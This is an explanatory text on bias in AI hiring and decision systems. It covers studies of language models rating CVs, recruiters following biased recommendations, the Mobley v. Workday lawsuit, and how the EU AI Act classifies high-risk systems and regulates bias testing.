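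Studies also differ in what they compare. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared CVs with names to the same CVs without them. One Gemini model rated an underqualified candidate for a fraud job lower when the CV had a name, whether the name suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or white person. A Claude model rated a well-qualified candidate for a human resources job higher with a man's or a woman's name than with none. A test that compares only men with women could miss both effects. They would matter to an employer who receives some CVs with names and some without.

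An employer therefore can't assume that a model will harm the groups that have historically faced discrimination, or that newer models have solved the problem. A preference for women is unfair to men who are rejected because of it, and discrimination law protects them too. The employer has to test the model with its own prompt and job descriptions, and repeat the test whenever the prompt or the model changes.

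### Do recruiters correct the model?

People who rely on a biased recommendation tend to copy it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, an experiment from 2025, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI system that preferred candidates of one race. Participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they had no recommendations or unbiased ones. When the recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 per cent of the time.

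The system's recommendations sometimes influenced even participants who thought them poor or unimportant. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. The improvement is modest, and a company would have to give the test to every recruiter.

The candidates had CVs of similar quality, so accepting a recommendation rarely meant choosing someone obviously worse. A series of such choices can be biased even if each one is reasonable. The experiment is realistic in that recruiters often have to choose between several good candidates. But the participants were not going to work with the people they picked, and a manager hiring for their own team might have looked more carefully.

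### Assessing the product and the hiring process

Whether staff can correct a recommendation also depends on the software and how the employer uses it. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an assessment of a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The researchers diagrammed the information available at each step and who or what made each decision, first for the tool and then for the municipality's own process. Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality's project used, though the firm received no payment for the academic research.

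The tool interviews candidates by chat. A separate part of the software translates each answer into a normalised form and scores it without access to the rest of the interview, which removes many clues about the candidate's background. The software then adds up the weighted scores and ranks the candidates. The provider's tests detected no bias by gender or ethnicity in its most used scoring models.

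Judged as a product, the tool looked fairly good. But in some cases the provider sent interviews to outside human assessors instead. They read the whole interview, so they could pick up clues that the software had removed. The provider's bias tests on the models did not cover these assessors. Recruiters could see every question, answer and score, but not whether a person or a model had given the score.

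The provider also emphasised that the tool only supported recruiters and made no hiring decisions. But recruiters could not edit the scores or change the ranking, so anyone who disagreed with a score had to work around it. With hundreds of applicants, most recruiters would be tempted to take the next name on the list instead.

The municipality's recruitment process had its own sources of bias before it added any AI. For jobs with many applicants, candidates recorded videos of themselves, and recruiters' first impressions depended heavily on how they looked and spoke. The recruiters then matched candidates to suitable vacancies, a step the tool did not have. Brännström and colleagues considered three ways to combine the tool with the municipality's process.

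| Use of the tool | What a biased low score could do |
|---|---|
| Early filter, after which staff discard the score | Exclude a borderline candidate whom a better score would have saved |
| Score shown beside the recruiter's assessment of the video | Influence the recruiter, with no rule on how much weight to give it |
| Replacement for the video interview, producing the shortlist | Keep a well-qualified candidate off the shortlist |

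In the first arrangement, anyone who met all the fixed requirements would advance automatically, so a low score could not exclude them. In the last, the same score could end a good candidate's application before any recruiter saw it. No test of the scoring model alone could have revealed this difference.

The last arrangement would remove the video, giving recruiters one less chance to judge candidates by appearance or accent. This might reduce one bias while making another harder to correct. Brännström and colleagues do not measure how candidates would have fared under any of the three arrangements, so they identify where harm could arise but not how often it would.

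Three months later, the municipality had added formal checkpoints and clearer records to its hiring process. These changes help even if the municipality never uses the tool.

### When many employers use the same model

If every employer uses the same model in the same way, an applicant may face the same mistake at each one, just as a borrower may when every bank buys the same credit score.

Suppose each of ten employers wrongly screens out 30 per cent of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a particular qualified applicant is

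0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. If they share a model that always gives her the same answer, the chance is 30 per cent. Each employer makes just as many mistakes as before, so none of them would see a difference in its own figures. But the mistakes now fall on the same people every time.

A few independent employers greatly reduce the chance that an applicant is rejected everywhere. If five of the ten share the model and the other five decide separately, the chance of ten rejections is 0.3^6, or about 0.07 per cent. The danger is therefore greatest in occupations or regions where nearly every employer uses one product.

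In practice, errors are correlated across employers but not identical. Employers advertise different jobs and write different prompts, and Karvonen and Marks showed that small changes in a prompt can change a model's preferences. These differences give applicants some accidental protection. They also mean that knowing how many companies bought a product isn't enough to tell how many applicants it has rejected for the same reason.

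### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal test of hiring software so far concerns Workday, a Californian company whose recruitment platform more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. He sued in February 2023. According to Reuters reporting relayed in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, some rejections came within hours, which led the plaintiffs to question whether a person had read the applications.

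The disputed features are matching and search tools rather than chatbots. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. The plaintiffs allege that the tools disadvantage Black people, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at qualifications.

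Mobley's run of rejections is suspicious but proves little by itself. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer, only about one person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But someone applying for very competitive jobs, with a 2 per cent chance each time, would have a 13 per cent chance of 100 straight rejections even without discrimination.

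Mobley's CV also lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. This is plausible, since Karvonen and Marks found that language models can infer race from a mention of Morehouse. In their experiments, though, the mention helped the candidate. Only tests of Workday's own tools could show whether it hurt Mobley.

Anti-discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 the court held that a software company can be liable as an "agent" of the employers that use its tools, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). The judge rejected the claim that Workday had intended to discriminate but let Mobley argue that its tools had a discriminatory effect. In May 2025 she allowed people aged 40 or over to join the age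 claim as a nationwide group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the legal standard for this preliminary step was lenient. More than 15,000 people have joined.

In June 2026 the judge, Rita Lin, also let claims under California law proceed in the same case. Workday had argued that the state's law did not cover people outside California who applied for jobs outside the state. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (2026) explains that the judge focused instead on the allegation that Workday designed and ran the tools at its California headquarters. She added that Workday could be directly liable for its own part in the screening, whether or not its customers were liable too.

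The same ruling allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. One plaintiff alleges that hiring tools can use medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, to screen out people who have been ill. A gap between two jobs may be enough, even if the applicant never mentions an illness. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

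Workday says publicly that it rigorously tests its products for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that it did not have to give its bias-testing data to the job applicants suing it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the material was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. According to PYMNTS, Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its audits. If so, the applicants could perhaps run some tests themselves.

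The plaintiffs also wanted the records of people who had applied to Workday's customers. The magistrate judge refused, and CDF Labor Law (2026) attributes the refusal to Workday's standard contract, under which the employers own the data. Some employers that received demands for the records had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The court urged everyone to find a solution together. It did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

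The privilege ruling may encourage more secrecy. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the results stay confidential. Companies might be more willing to look for bias if the results can't be used against them. But applicants and customers would then have to take companies' word that their tools passed.

The plaintiffs' own lawyers caused some of the delay. In January 2026 they asked for six more months, saying that Workday had produced evidence late or incompletely (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2026). The judge said there were signs the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel" (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

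In September 2026 the plaintiffs in the Workday case asked the court to let them represent everyone affected in a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the group of people who had joined the age claim. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer chooses and configures the features, and that two different companies built them using different data. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored the overwhelming majority of the people in the age group.

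The argument about configuration is serious. The same tool would have had very different effects if one employer used a score to reject people automatically and another ignored it, as in the municipality's three options. That is a reason to examine employers separately, or at least in groups that used the features in the same way.

Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the disputed features seem to have made no difference, because the plaintiffs describe rejections or silence both from 112 employers that had switched one on and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail anyway, so the plaintiffs would have many rejections from both groups even if the features were biased. To find out whether they were, someone would have to compare how often similar applicants of different ages or races got through at each kind of employer.

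Workday also criticises the plaintiffs' expert for not analysing age, but the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include ages. Judge Lin is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027.

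## How the EU AI Act classifies systems by intended use

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires companies to classify a system before they sell it, whereas the judge in the Workday case has to work out how hiring software treated people who applied for jobs years ago. The classification depends mainly on what the system is for. The Act bans some uses and calls others high-risk. Companies that develop or use high-risk systems will have to meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight. Most AI systems fall into neither group.

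The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May 2026, with examples for each listed use. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a consultation on the draft ran until 23 July and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. It does not seem to have done so by early December.

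### Six questions in order

The company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name is the provider. The organisation that uses it is the deployer. The provider classifies the system by answering six questions:

1. Is it an AI system?
2. Does the Act prohibit the use?
3. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent check under EU product law?
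4. Does Annex III of the Act list the use?
5. If so, does one of four exemptions apply?
6. Does the system profile people, which cancels any exemption?

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The European Commission stresses that not all software that automates decisions meets this definition. A model that learned from past benefit claims which new ones to flag clearly does, but a rule that an official wrote by hand does not, however harmful it is. If a program had automatically applied the Dutch rule on reclaiming a family's whole childcare benefit over a missing signature, it would probably have been outside the Act. Short formulas learned from data are harder to classify. For example, a computer used Broward County's data to derive Cynthia Rudin's rules for predicting a new arrest, but a clerk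 could apply them without a computer.

The European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, recognising emotions at work or in schools, and indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet to build a face recognition database. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026.

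*Article 6* of the Act contains two routes into the high-risk class. One covers products and their safety components, such as an AI application in robot-assisted surgery, but only if EU product law requires an independent body to assess the product. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act and clarified what a safety component is. A feature that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not have a safety function, but it can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

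The other route is Annex III, which applies to most of the systems in the earlier sections. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the uses that the annex names are high-risk. The law enforcement entries, for example, include scores that predict reoffending but not software that plans patrol shifts. A listed use may still be illegal under data protection law or national law.

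### What the exemptions cover

The exemptions are for systems that carry out a listed use but hardly influence the decision. The provider has to show that the system does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as correcting the grammar of a written decision.
- It compares completed human decisions with earlier ones to find unusual patterns, and nobody changes a decision without a proper review.
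- It prepares for an assessment, for example by looking up the legal provisions that an official will need.

The European Commission interprets these conditions narrowly. A tool that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt. If it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", it loses the exemption, because the labels could affect what the official reads.

The Commission also says there is no separate test of a system's risk. A provider cannot exempt a tool that ranks CVs by showing that it treated every group equally in trials, because ranking is not one of the four exempt tasks. A tool that translates benefit applications is exempt because translation does not decide whether someone qualifies, even though an applicant could lose the benefit if the tool translates a monthly income as a weekly one. The exemption therefore depends more on the kind of task than on the damage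 an error could do.

An AI system that profiles people cannot be exempted from high-risk classification. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability, finances or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. In one of the Commission's examples, a company uses AI to check whether recruiters have departed from its usual hiring patterns. The system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters, although checking for such departures could otherwise qualify for an exemption.

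The credit, welfare and reoffending scores in the earlier sections all evaluate people in this way. The exemptions are mainly useful for supporting software, which might collect files, check that a form is complete or book an appointment.

### A border gate, a database and a street camera

An automatic gate at an airport photographs a traveller and compares the picture with the one on the passport's chip. The gate uses a trained model, so it is an AI system. The Act does not prohibit this check. Annex III lists remote biometric identification, but not systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. It also lists the identification of people at borders, except for verifying travel documents. If product safety law does not cover the gate, it is not high-risk, and its provider does not need an exemption.

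If the border police also compare each traveller's picture with a database of criminals, such as one held by Interpol, the European Commission classifies this as remote biometric identification, which is high-risk. No exemption applies, because officers will stop people on the basis of a match.

The camera and the model may be the same as before, but there are many more opportunities for a false match. If each comparison independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, searching a database of 500,000 people would match about 39 per cent of innocent travellers with somebody in it.

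The Act prohibits police from running the same search on live pictures of people walking across a public square, with three exceptions. Police may use live searches to find missing people and the victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life, and to find suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. A live search that meets the conditions of an exception is high-risk. The British cameras in the earlier section are outside the EU, so these limits do not apply to them.

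The ban covers only live searches for law enforcement. When police search a database with a still from a burglary, the system is high-risk but not prohibited. The same is true when a shop uses live cameras for its own purposes to look for known shoplifters, although data protection law may forbid this.

The Commission's treatment of the border gate is hard to reconcile with some of its other examples. "Remote" means the system identifies people without their active involvement. At the entrance to a fenced-off public event, visitors might have to face a scanner that compares them with a terrorism watchlist. The Commission does not consider this remote, because visitors know about the check and consciously take part. It says the same about cameras used to check for banned fans at a stadium entrance, and even about searches using a photograph that police take of a suspect in custody. But a traveller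 at the border gate also deliberately looks into the camera. Perhaps the difference is that the traveller only meant to take part in the passport check.

Whether identification is remote hardly matters for border police, because the separate entry on border control covers both kinds. It matters more to an innocent fan who looks like a banned one. The stadium can turn him away using a system outside the high-risk class, even though comparing him with a list of strangers carries the same kind of risk as the search at the border.

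### Who decides what a system is for

The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, so providers have a reason to describe a risky system as less risky than it is. The draft guidelines limit this in several ways.

Adding human review does not change a system's listed use. A tool that ranks applicants is still a tool for selecting applicants, even when a recruiter can overrule it. The human's role matters only as evidence for an exemption, for example if the system prepares files that an official then assesses. This rule seems right, because participants in Wilson and Sim's experiment readily followed biased hiring recommendations.

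When systems work together, providers must also assess them as a whole. Suppose a company sells a module that extracts skills from CVs, one that compares the skills with a vacancy, and one that sorts the results. The first might be exempt on its own. If the company configures all three to produce a shortlist, the European Commission treats them as a single high-risk system. The same applies to AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of actions and can pass work to each other. A separate tool that only schedules interviews can still be exempt, as long as it doesn't influence who gets one.

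General-purpose systems are harder to classify because their providers often advertise them for almost anything. If a provider presents a chatbot as suitable for a broad range of tasks and does not consistently exclude high-risk ones, the European Commission considers those tasks part of its intended purpose. The chatbot can then be high-risk as a whole. Banning its use for recruitment in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show a recruiter using it to compare candidates. To avoid the high-risk class, the provider has to state the limits clearly in all its material.

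Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the developer of a general-purpose model has no single context to examine. The developer can partly address this by saying which uses it does not support, which narrows the range of contexts. But it loses possible customers by doing so, and some users will ignore the restriction.

Article 25 of the Act covers customers who change a system's purpose. The bank in the earlier example uses predictions of non-payment to send leaflets about budgeting advice. The Commission excludes systems that give customers tailored information from the credit scoring entry, as long as they play no part in assessing creditworthiness. If the bank starts using the predictions to refuse loans, it turns the system into a high-risk one and becomes responsible as its provider. A company can also become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifying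 one.

An employer who asks a chatbot to rank CVs when its developer has clearly excluded recruitment may be in the same position as the bank, though it is less clear whether typing a request counts as modifying the system's purpose. If it does, a small company could take on duties it can do little to fulfil, because it cannot inspect the training data or change the model's internal calculations. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

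### Classifying the earlier cases

The table applies the draft guidelines to the systems from the earlier sections, as if organisations in the EU used them.

| System and use | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| CV tool that converts files or puts degrees into standard categories | Exempt | It prepares applications without evaluating them |
| CV tool that scores or ranks applicants | High-risk | Annex III lists the selection of applicants, and the tool evaluates people |
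| Credit score for loans, housing or phone contracts | High-risk | The score affects access to essential services, even if another company makes the decision |
| Welfare fraud score | High-risk | A flag can delay or stop a benefit |
| Reoffending score for people in custody or already convicted | High-risk | Annex III lists it, unless the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality, which the Act prohibits |
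| Cost score that a public hospital uses to allocate extra care | Doubtful, probably high-risk | It helps decide who receives a limited public service |
| The same score in a private hospital acting for itself | Doubtful, perhaps not high-risk | The entry on healthcare covers only public authorities and those acting for them |

A tool that summarises CVs falls between reformatting and ranking. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, as long as the official must also review the relevant information in the reports. By analogy, the three-line summary of Farah's CV might be exempt if the recruiter always opens the full document. If the recruiter rejects people after reading only the summary, the tool acts as a filter. The provider has to classify the tool before knowing how its customers will use it. A chatbot that improves Farah's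 CV at her request is outside the recruitment entry, even if the same model could rank applicants.

A credit score counts as high-risk even if the agency that produces it lends no money. Similarly, the CJEU decided that such a score can itself be a decision. A score used only for holiday loans or premium credit cards would not be high-risk, because the Commission does not regard these as essential services. The provider would have to show that the system had no other intended use.

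The credit entry also excludes systems whose main purpose is to detect financial fraud, even if their output later feeds into a credit assessment. There is no such exception for benefits, so a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even when a human then decides whether to accuse anyone. This is sensible, because the Dutch cases showed how much harm an investigation can do before anyone reaches a decision. The different treatment of banks is harder to defend, because a customer whom a fraud detector wrongly flags may lose a loan.

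The Act bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality. It allows such predictions, as a high-risk use, if they support a human assessment already based on objective facts linking the person to a crime. The Commission reasons that an arrest or a conviction provides these facts. By that reasoning, an EU court could use a score like COMPAS at a bail hearing, but police could not use the same score to pick future offenders from the general population.

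The Commission's reasoning is open to challenge because a conviction is good evidence of a past crime, but the score predicts a new one. If the formula uses only age and criminal record, the prediction still comes from profiling, whatever facts the police have about the earlier offence. The draft does not fully resolve this, and a court might reach a different conclusion.

The hospital score is the least certain case in the table. The Commission considers a system high-risk if a local authority uses it to distribute limited hours of home care. A public hospital that gives a few patients a dedicated nurse is doing something similar. But the Commission does not consider a system high-risk if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses the results to prioritise or exclude patients. The hospital in the study did use its scores to prioritise patients.

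If a private hospital uses the score on its own behalf, this entry does not apply. The software could still be high-risk as a medical device that needs an independent assessment, which would depend on its stated medical purpose. Annex III also lists risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, so an insurer that used the same cost forecast to set premiums would have a high-risk system.

The face check that led to the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang losing his account is another doubtful case. It compared him with his own picture, so it is outside the biometric entry in Annex III. But the employment entry covers systems that make decisions about ending a working relationship, and the Commission says that permanently suspending a worker's platform account can have that effect. The check may remain outside the high-risk class if it only sends the pictures to a member of staff to look at, but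 it probably falls within the employment entry if it closes accounts after several failures.

### Serious uses that are not on the list

The hospital example shows how a fixed list can miss a harmful use. A private hospital using the same score could overlook patients as easily as a public one could. Critics can find similar gaps in other areas.

Annex III does not cover software that predicts where crimes will happen, as long as it does not link those crimes to identifiable people. If police send more patrols to a neighbourhood because of such a forecast, residents can face more stops and arrests even though no system has scored them individually.

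Gaps can also arise from the way a state or company organises a decision. The European Commission says that tax relief is not a public benefit under Annex III, even if it supports people financially. The Dutch childcare model scored applications for a benefit, so it would be high-risk today. If the government had provided the same support through tax relief, the entry on benefits would not cover a model that checked the claims. Similarly, a bank's system for assessing creditworthiness is high-risk, but a separate system that only sets interest rates is not. A biased pricing system could make loans more expensive for a minority without refusing anyone.

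The main argument for a short list is that it spares the companies behind most systems the cost of complying with rules meant for serious risks. It also makes companies' obligations fairly clear. Discrimination and data protection law still apply to systems that are not on the list. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses that meet the criteria in Article 7, without a new law.

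These powers help, but they will not fill every gap. The Commission can add a use only if it belongs to one of the eight existing areas, and it can also remove uses. No addition to Annex III would cover rules that humans wrote by hand, since these are not AI systems. The US rule on patient care tools is broader in this respect because it includes ordinary flowcharts.

### Providers classify their own systems

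The Act leaves providers to classify their own products. This creates a conflict of interest, because a provider can avoid most of the cost of compliance by finding a reason not to call its product high-risk.

A provider that claims an exemption must write down why it applies and why the system does not profile people, and must register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can ask for this assessment, investigate the classification and order corrections. They can also fine a provider that deliberately misclassified a system to avoid the rules. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council simplified the registration but kept it because they considered it crucial for supervision and public accountability.

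But providers register only the systems they accept are on the list. If the maker of the hospital score decides that its product is not on the list, it has no exemption to claim and nothing to register. Such systems may be the hardest for authorities to find, and a journalist searching the database for questionable exemptions would not find them either.

It would be slow for authorities to classify every product independently, and they would face the same unclear cases. In 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the German initiative appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems that companies used. It judged 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not decide about the remaining 40 per cent. The share of high-risk systems in that sample could have been anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent.

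The figures are based on a draft of the law that did not include the Commission's examples, so they do not show how much uncertainty remains. The new guidelines would settle many ordinary cases, such as tools that schedule interviews. They would help less with the summary of Farah's CV, because the answer depends on how a recruiter reads it. Spot checks would probably be more useful in such cases than a second opinion on the provider's paperwork, since inspectors could watch what recruiters do with the summaries.

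### One class for very different risks

The municipality's three options for its chat interview tool carried very different risks for applicants, but the tool is high-risk under the Act in all three because it evaluates applicants.

Systems that offer help can be in the same class as those that check for fraud. The European Commission considers a system high-risk if a public authority uses it both to invite people to a health screening and to evaluate whether they are eligible. By the same reasoning, a model that identifies residents who qualify for welfare but have not applied could be high-risk. Amsterdam's fraud model would be in the same class, although its mistakes could do far more harm. The welfare model might fall outside the class if the city used it only to identify people who might need help and assessed their eligibility later.

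Regulators could instead try to calculate the risk of each system. For the fraud check, they would need to know how many people the city will wrongly flag, how long payments will stop and how much that harms each family. A provider rarely knows any of this before the system is in use. The harms also differ in kind, so a precise total could give a false impression of accuracy.

A broad category is easier to apply than such a calculation, and a provider can plan for it. But a buyer can learn very little from the label "high-risk" about how dangerous the system will be in a particular office. The buyer still has to look at the threshold, the time staff have for each case and what happens after an error.

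A system's class may also stay the same while its risk grows. Suppose a recruiter used to read every CV after looking at its score but now has time to open only the top ten. Paz warned about this kind of change, but it does not affect the tool's class, because the tool was already high-risk. Article 25 helps only when someone gives the system a new purpose, and this tool's purpose has always been to select applicants.

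### Designing around the categories

Companies can respond to the rules by changing what they sell, and some of these changes would make people safer. For example, a provider might remove the ranking feature from its recruitment software and leave only a tool that puts CVs into a common format, so that recruiters have to read them.

Other changes would affect only the paperwork. A company could call its ranking a "relevance sort", or sell it as an add-on to an exempt tool. The rule on combined systems makes this harder, because the provider has to consider what the parts do together. The rule on consistent marketing makes it risky to sell a product to recruiters while telling regulators it is for something else.

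The Act's rules work less well when a system's parts come from different companies. An employer might combine one supplier's tool for extracting skills from CVs with another supplier's general spreadsheet assistant to rank applicants. Perhaps neither supplier intended this use. The employer could become the provider of the combined system, but it may not realise that, and the authorities may not find out.

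A company could also replace its model with rules that its staff write, so that the product is no longer an AI system. This would be an improvement for some decisions, because applicants could read the rules and dispute them. But handwritten rules can be biased too. For example, Dutch officials investigated every applicant with Ghanaian nationality without using a model.

### When the classification starts to matter

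The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council said the delay was due to late technical standards and governments not setting up the necessary authorities in time.

The standards are supposed to specify how companies can comply. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The delay gives companies a better chance to comply but leaves applicants and benefit claimants without the Act's main protections for longer.

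If a provider put a high-risk system on the market before a cut-off date in the Act, it can keep selling copies of it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. After December 2027, a private employer could therefore still buy an old CV-ranking tool that does not meet them. Systems for public authorities, such as a welfare fraud score, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

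## What the AI Act requires on bias and opacity

The provider of a system classed as high-risk under the AI Act must check the data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Some organisations that use the system must assess how it could affect people's rights, and a person can ask for an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. The Act sets no limit on how much bias is acceptable. Most of the information it requires goes to customers and regulators, and little reaches the people the system evaluates.

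### Examining the data

Article 10 covers the data that providers use to train and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers must also consider the place and setting in which customers will use the system. COMPAS compared defendants in Wisconsin with a national sample, the kind of mismatch this rule should prevent.

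Providers must examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable steps to reduce them. Article 10 specifically mentions feedback, where a system's outputs affect the data it receives later. If a welfare model sends more investigators to foreign applicants, the investigators will find more mistakes in that group. A new model trained on those records would then rate foreign applicants as riskier, even if both groups made mistakes equally often.

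Providers also have to state what they assume the data measure. The developer of the American hospital score would have had to write down that it used the following year's spending to represent a patient's need for care. Doing so would not have fixed the score, but it would have let a reviewer question the assumption without seeing any code.

Even a system trained on good data can make more errors for some groups than for others, because some bias appears only at certain thresholds, and the customer chooses the threshold. In the laboratory test, the British police software returned false candidates for Black women at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90. A provider that tested only at 0.90 could truthfully report that it found no false positives. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to document the system's accuracy for specific groups and any potentially discriminatory effects.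 The accuracy figures help a customer only if they apply to the threshold it uses.

### Why testing for bias needs sensitive data

A provider has to know who belongs to which ethnic group to find out whether a model wrongly flags one group more often than another. But the GDPR forbids processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. It does not give sex, age or nationality this special protection, so testing for bias against women is legally easier than testing for bias against an ethnic minority.

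A provider could guess people's ethnicity from their names or addresses, but wrong guesses hide part of the bias. Suppose a model wrongly flags 30 per cent of innocent people in a minority and 10 per cent of other innocent people. The two groups are equally large, and the provider guesses correctly for 80 per cent of each. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors, the provider will measure a rate of

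0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 per cent

for the people it believes belong to the minority, and 14 per cent for the rest. A gap of 20 percentage points then looks like one of 12.

Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use the real data to find and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council justify this by the substantial public interest in protecting people from discrimination. They also wanted providers to be able to use the data before the high-risk duties begin, so that they could prepare. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text, which sets six conditions:

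- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to them.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
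- The provider's records explain why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The conditions protect people whose ethnicity or illness could otherwise end up in a marketing database. They also make some useful tests harder. Amsterdam's welfare model seemed to treat nationalities almost equally after the city corrected it, but the bias reversed in live use. A provider that deletes ethnicity data after such a correction may have to collect them again to discover that the correction failed. The ban on sharing also makes it hard for outside researchers to repeat a test, although they could send their calculations to the provider to run, as the journalists did in Amsterdam.

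Article 4a does not make sensitive data available where nobody has collected them. European lenders usually do not record ethnicity, and applicants do not have to state it. A provider might ask volunteers for it, but people who distrust the system may be the least likely to answer.

For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a allows but does not require providers and deployers to use sensitive data. They must meet the same six conditions, and the use must be strictly necessary to deal with biases likely to cause serious effects of the kinds listed in Article 10. The permission also covers deployers of high-risk systems, so an employer could test a CV-ranking tool on its own applicants, but Article 4a does not require it to. The European Parliament and Council give the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from using public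 services.

### A duty to look for bias without a measure of fairness

Even when a provider has the data to find differences between groups, the Act does not specify which differences matter or how large they may be. Legal scholars Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer found that the Act mentions fairness in its introductory recitals but does not require systems to be fair (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026). The European Parliament had proposed a fairness principle, but the final law left it out.

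Different measures of bias can give opposite results. A provider of Amsterdam's first welfare model could have presented the model as biased against either Dutch or non-Dutch applicants, depending on which measure the provider chose.

Davis and Schwemer expect that if fairness gains any practical meaning under the Act, it will come from technical standards or from related duties such as non-discrimination. If a company follows a harmonised standard that the EU has recognised, regulators presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company may use another method, but it has to show that the method meets those requirements.

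The only harmonised standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and checks its work. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft, so for now providers preparing for the rules must look for bias without an agreed way to show that they have looked hard enough.

### Who should decide what is fair?

Without a standard, the provider chooses the measure. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including CV ranking and credit scoring, the provider also checks its own compliance without an outside body. It could try several measures and report the one on which its product does best. A common standard would make this harder and let buyers compare products. It would also save small companies from inventing their own method.

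But standards bodies are private organisations, and unelected engineers and company representatives write their rules. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, Mantelero (2024) argues that these bodies lack expertise in fundamental rights. They are used to questions that a test can answer, such as how much weight a ladder should hold, rather than value judgements such as how many innocent people a court may jail to prevent one crime.

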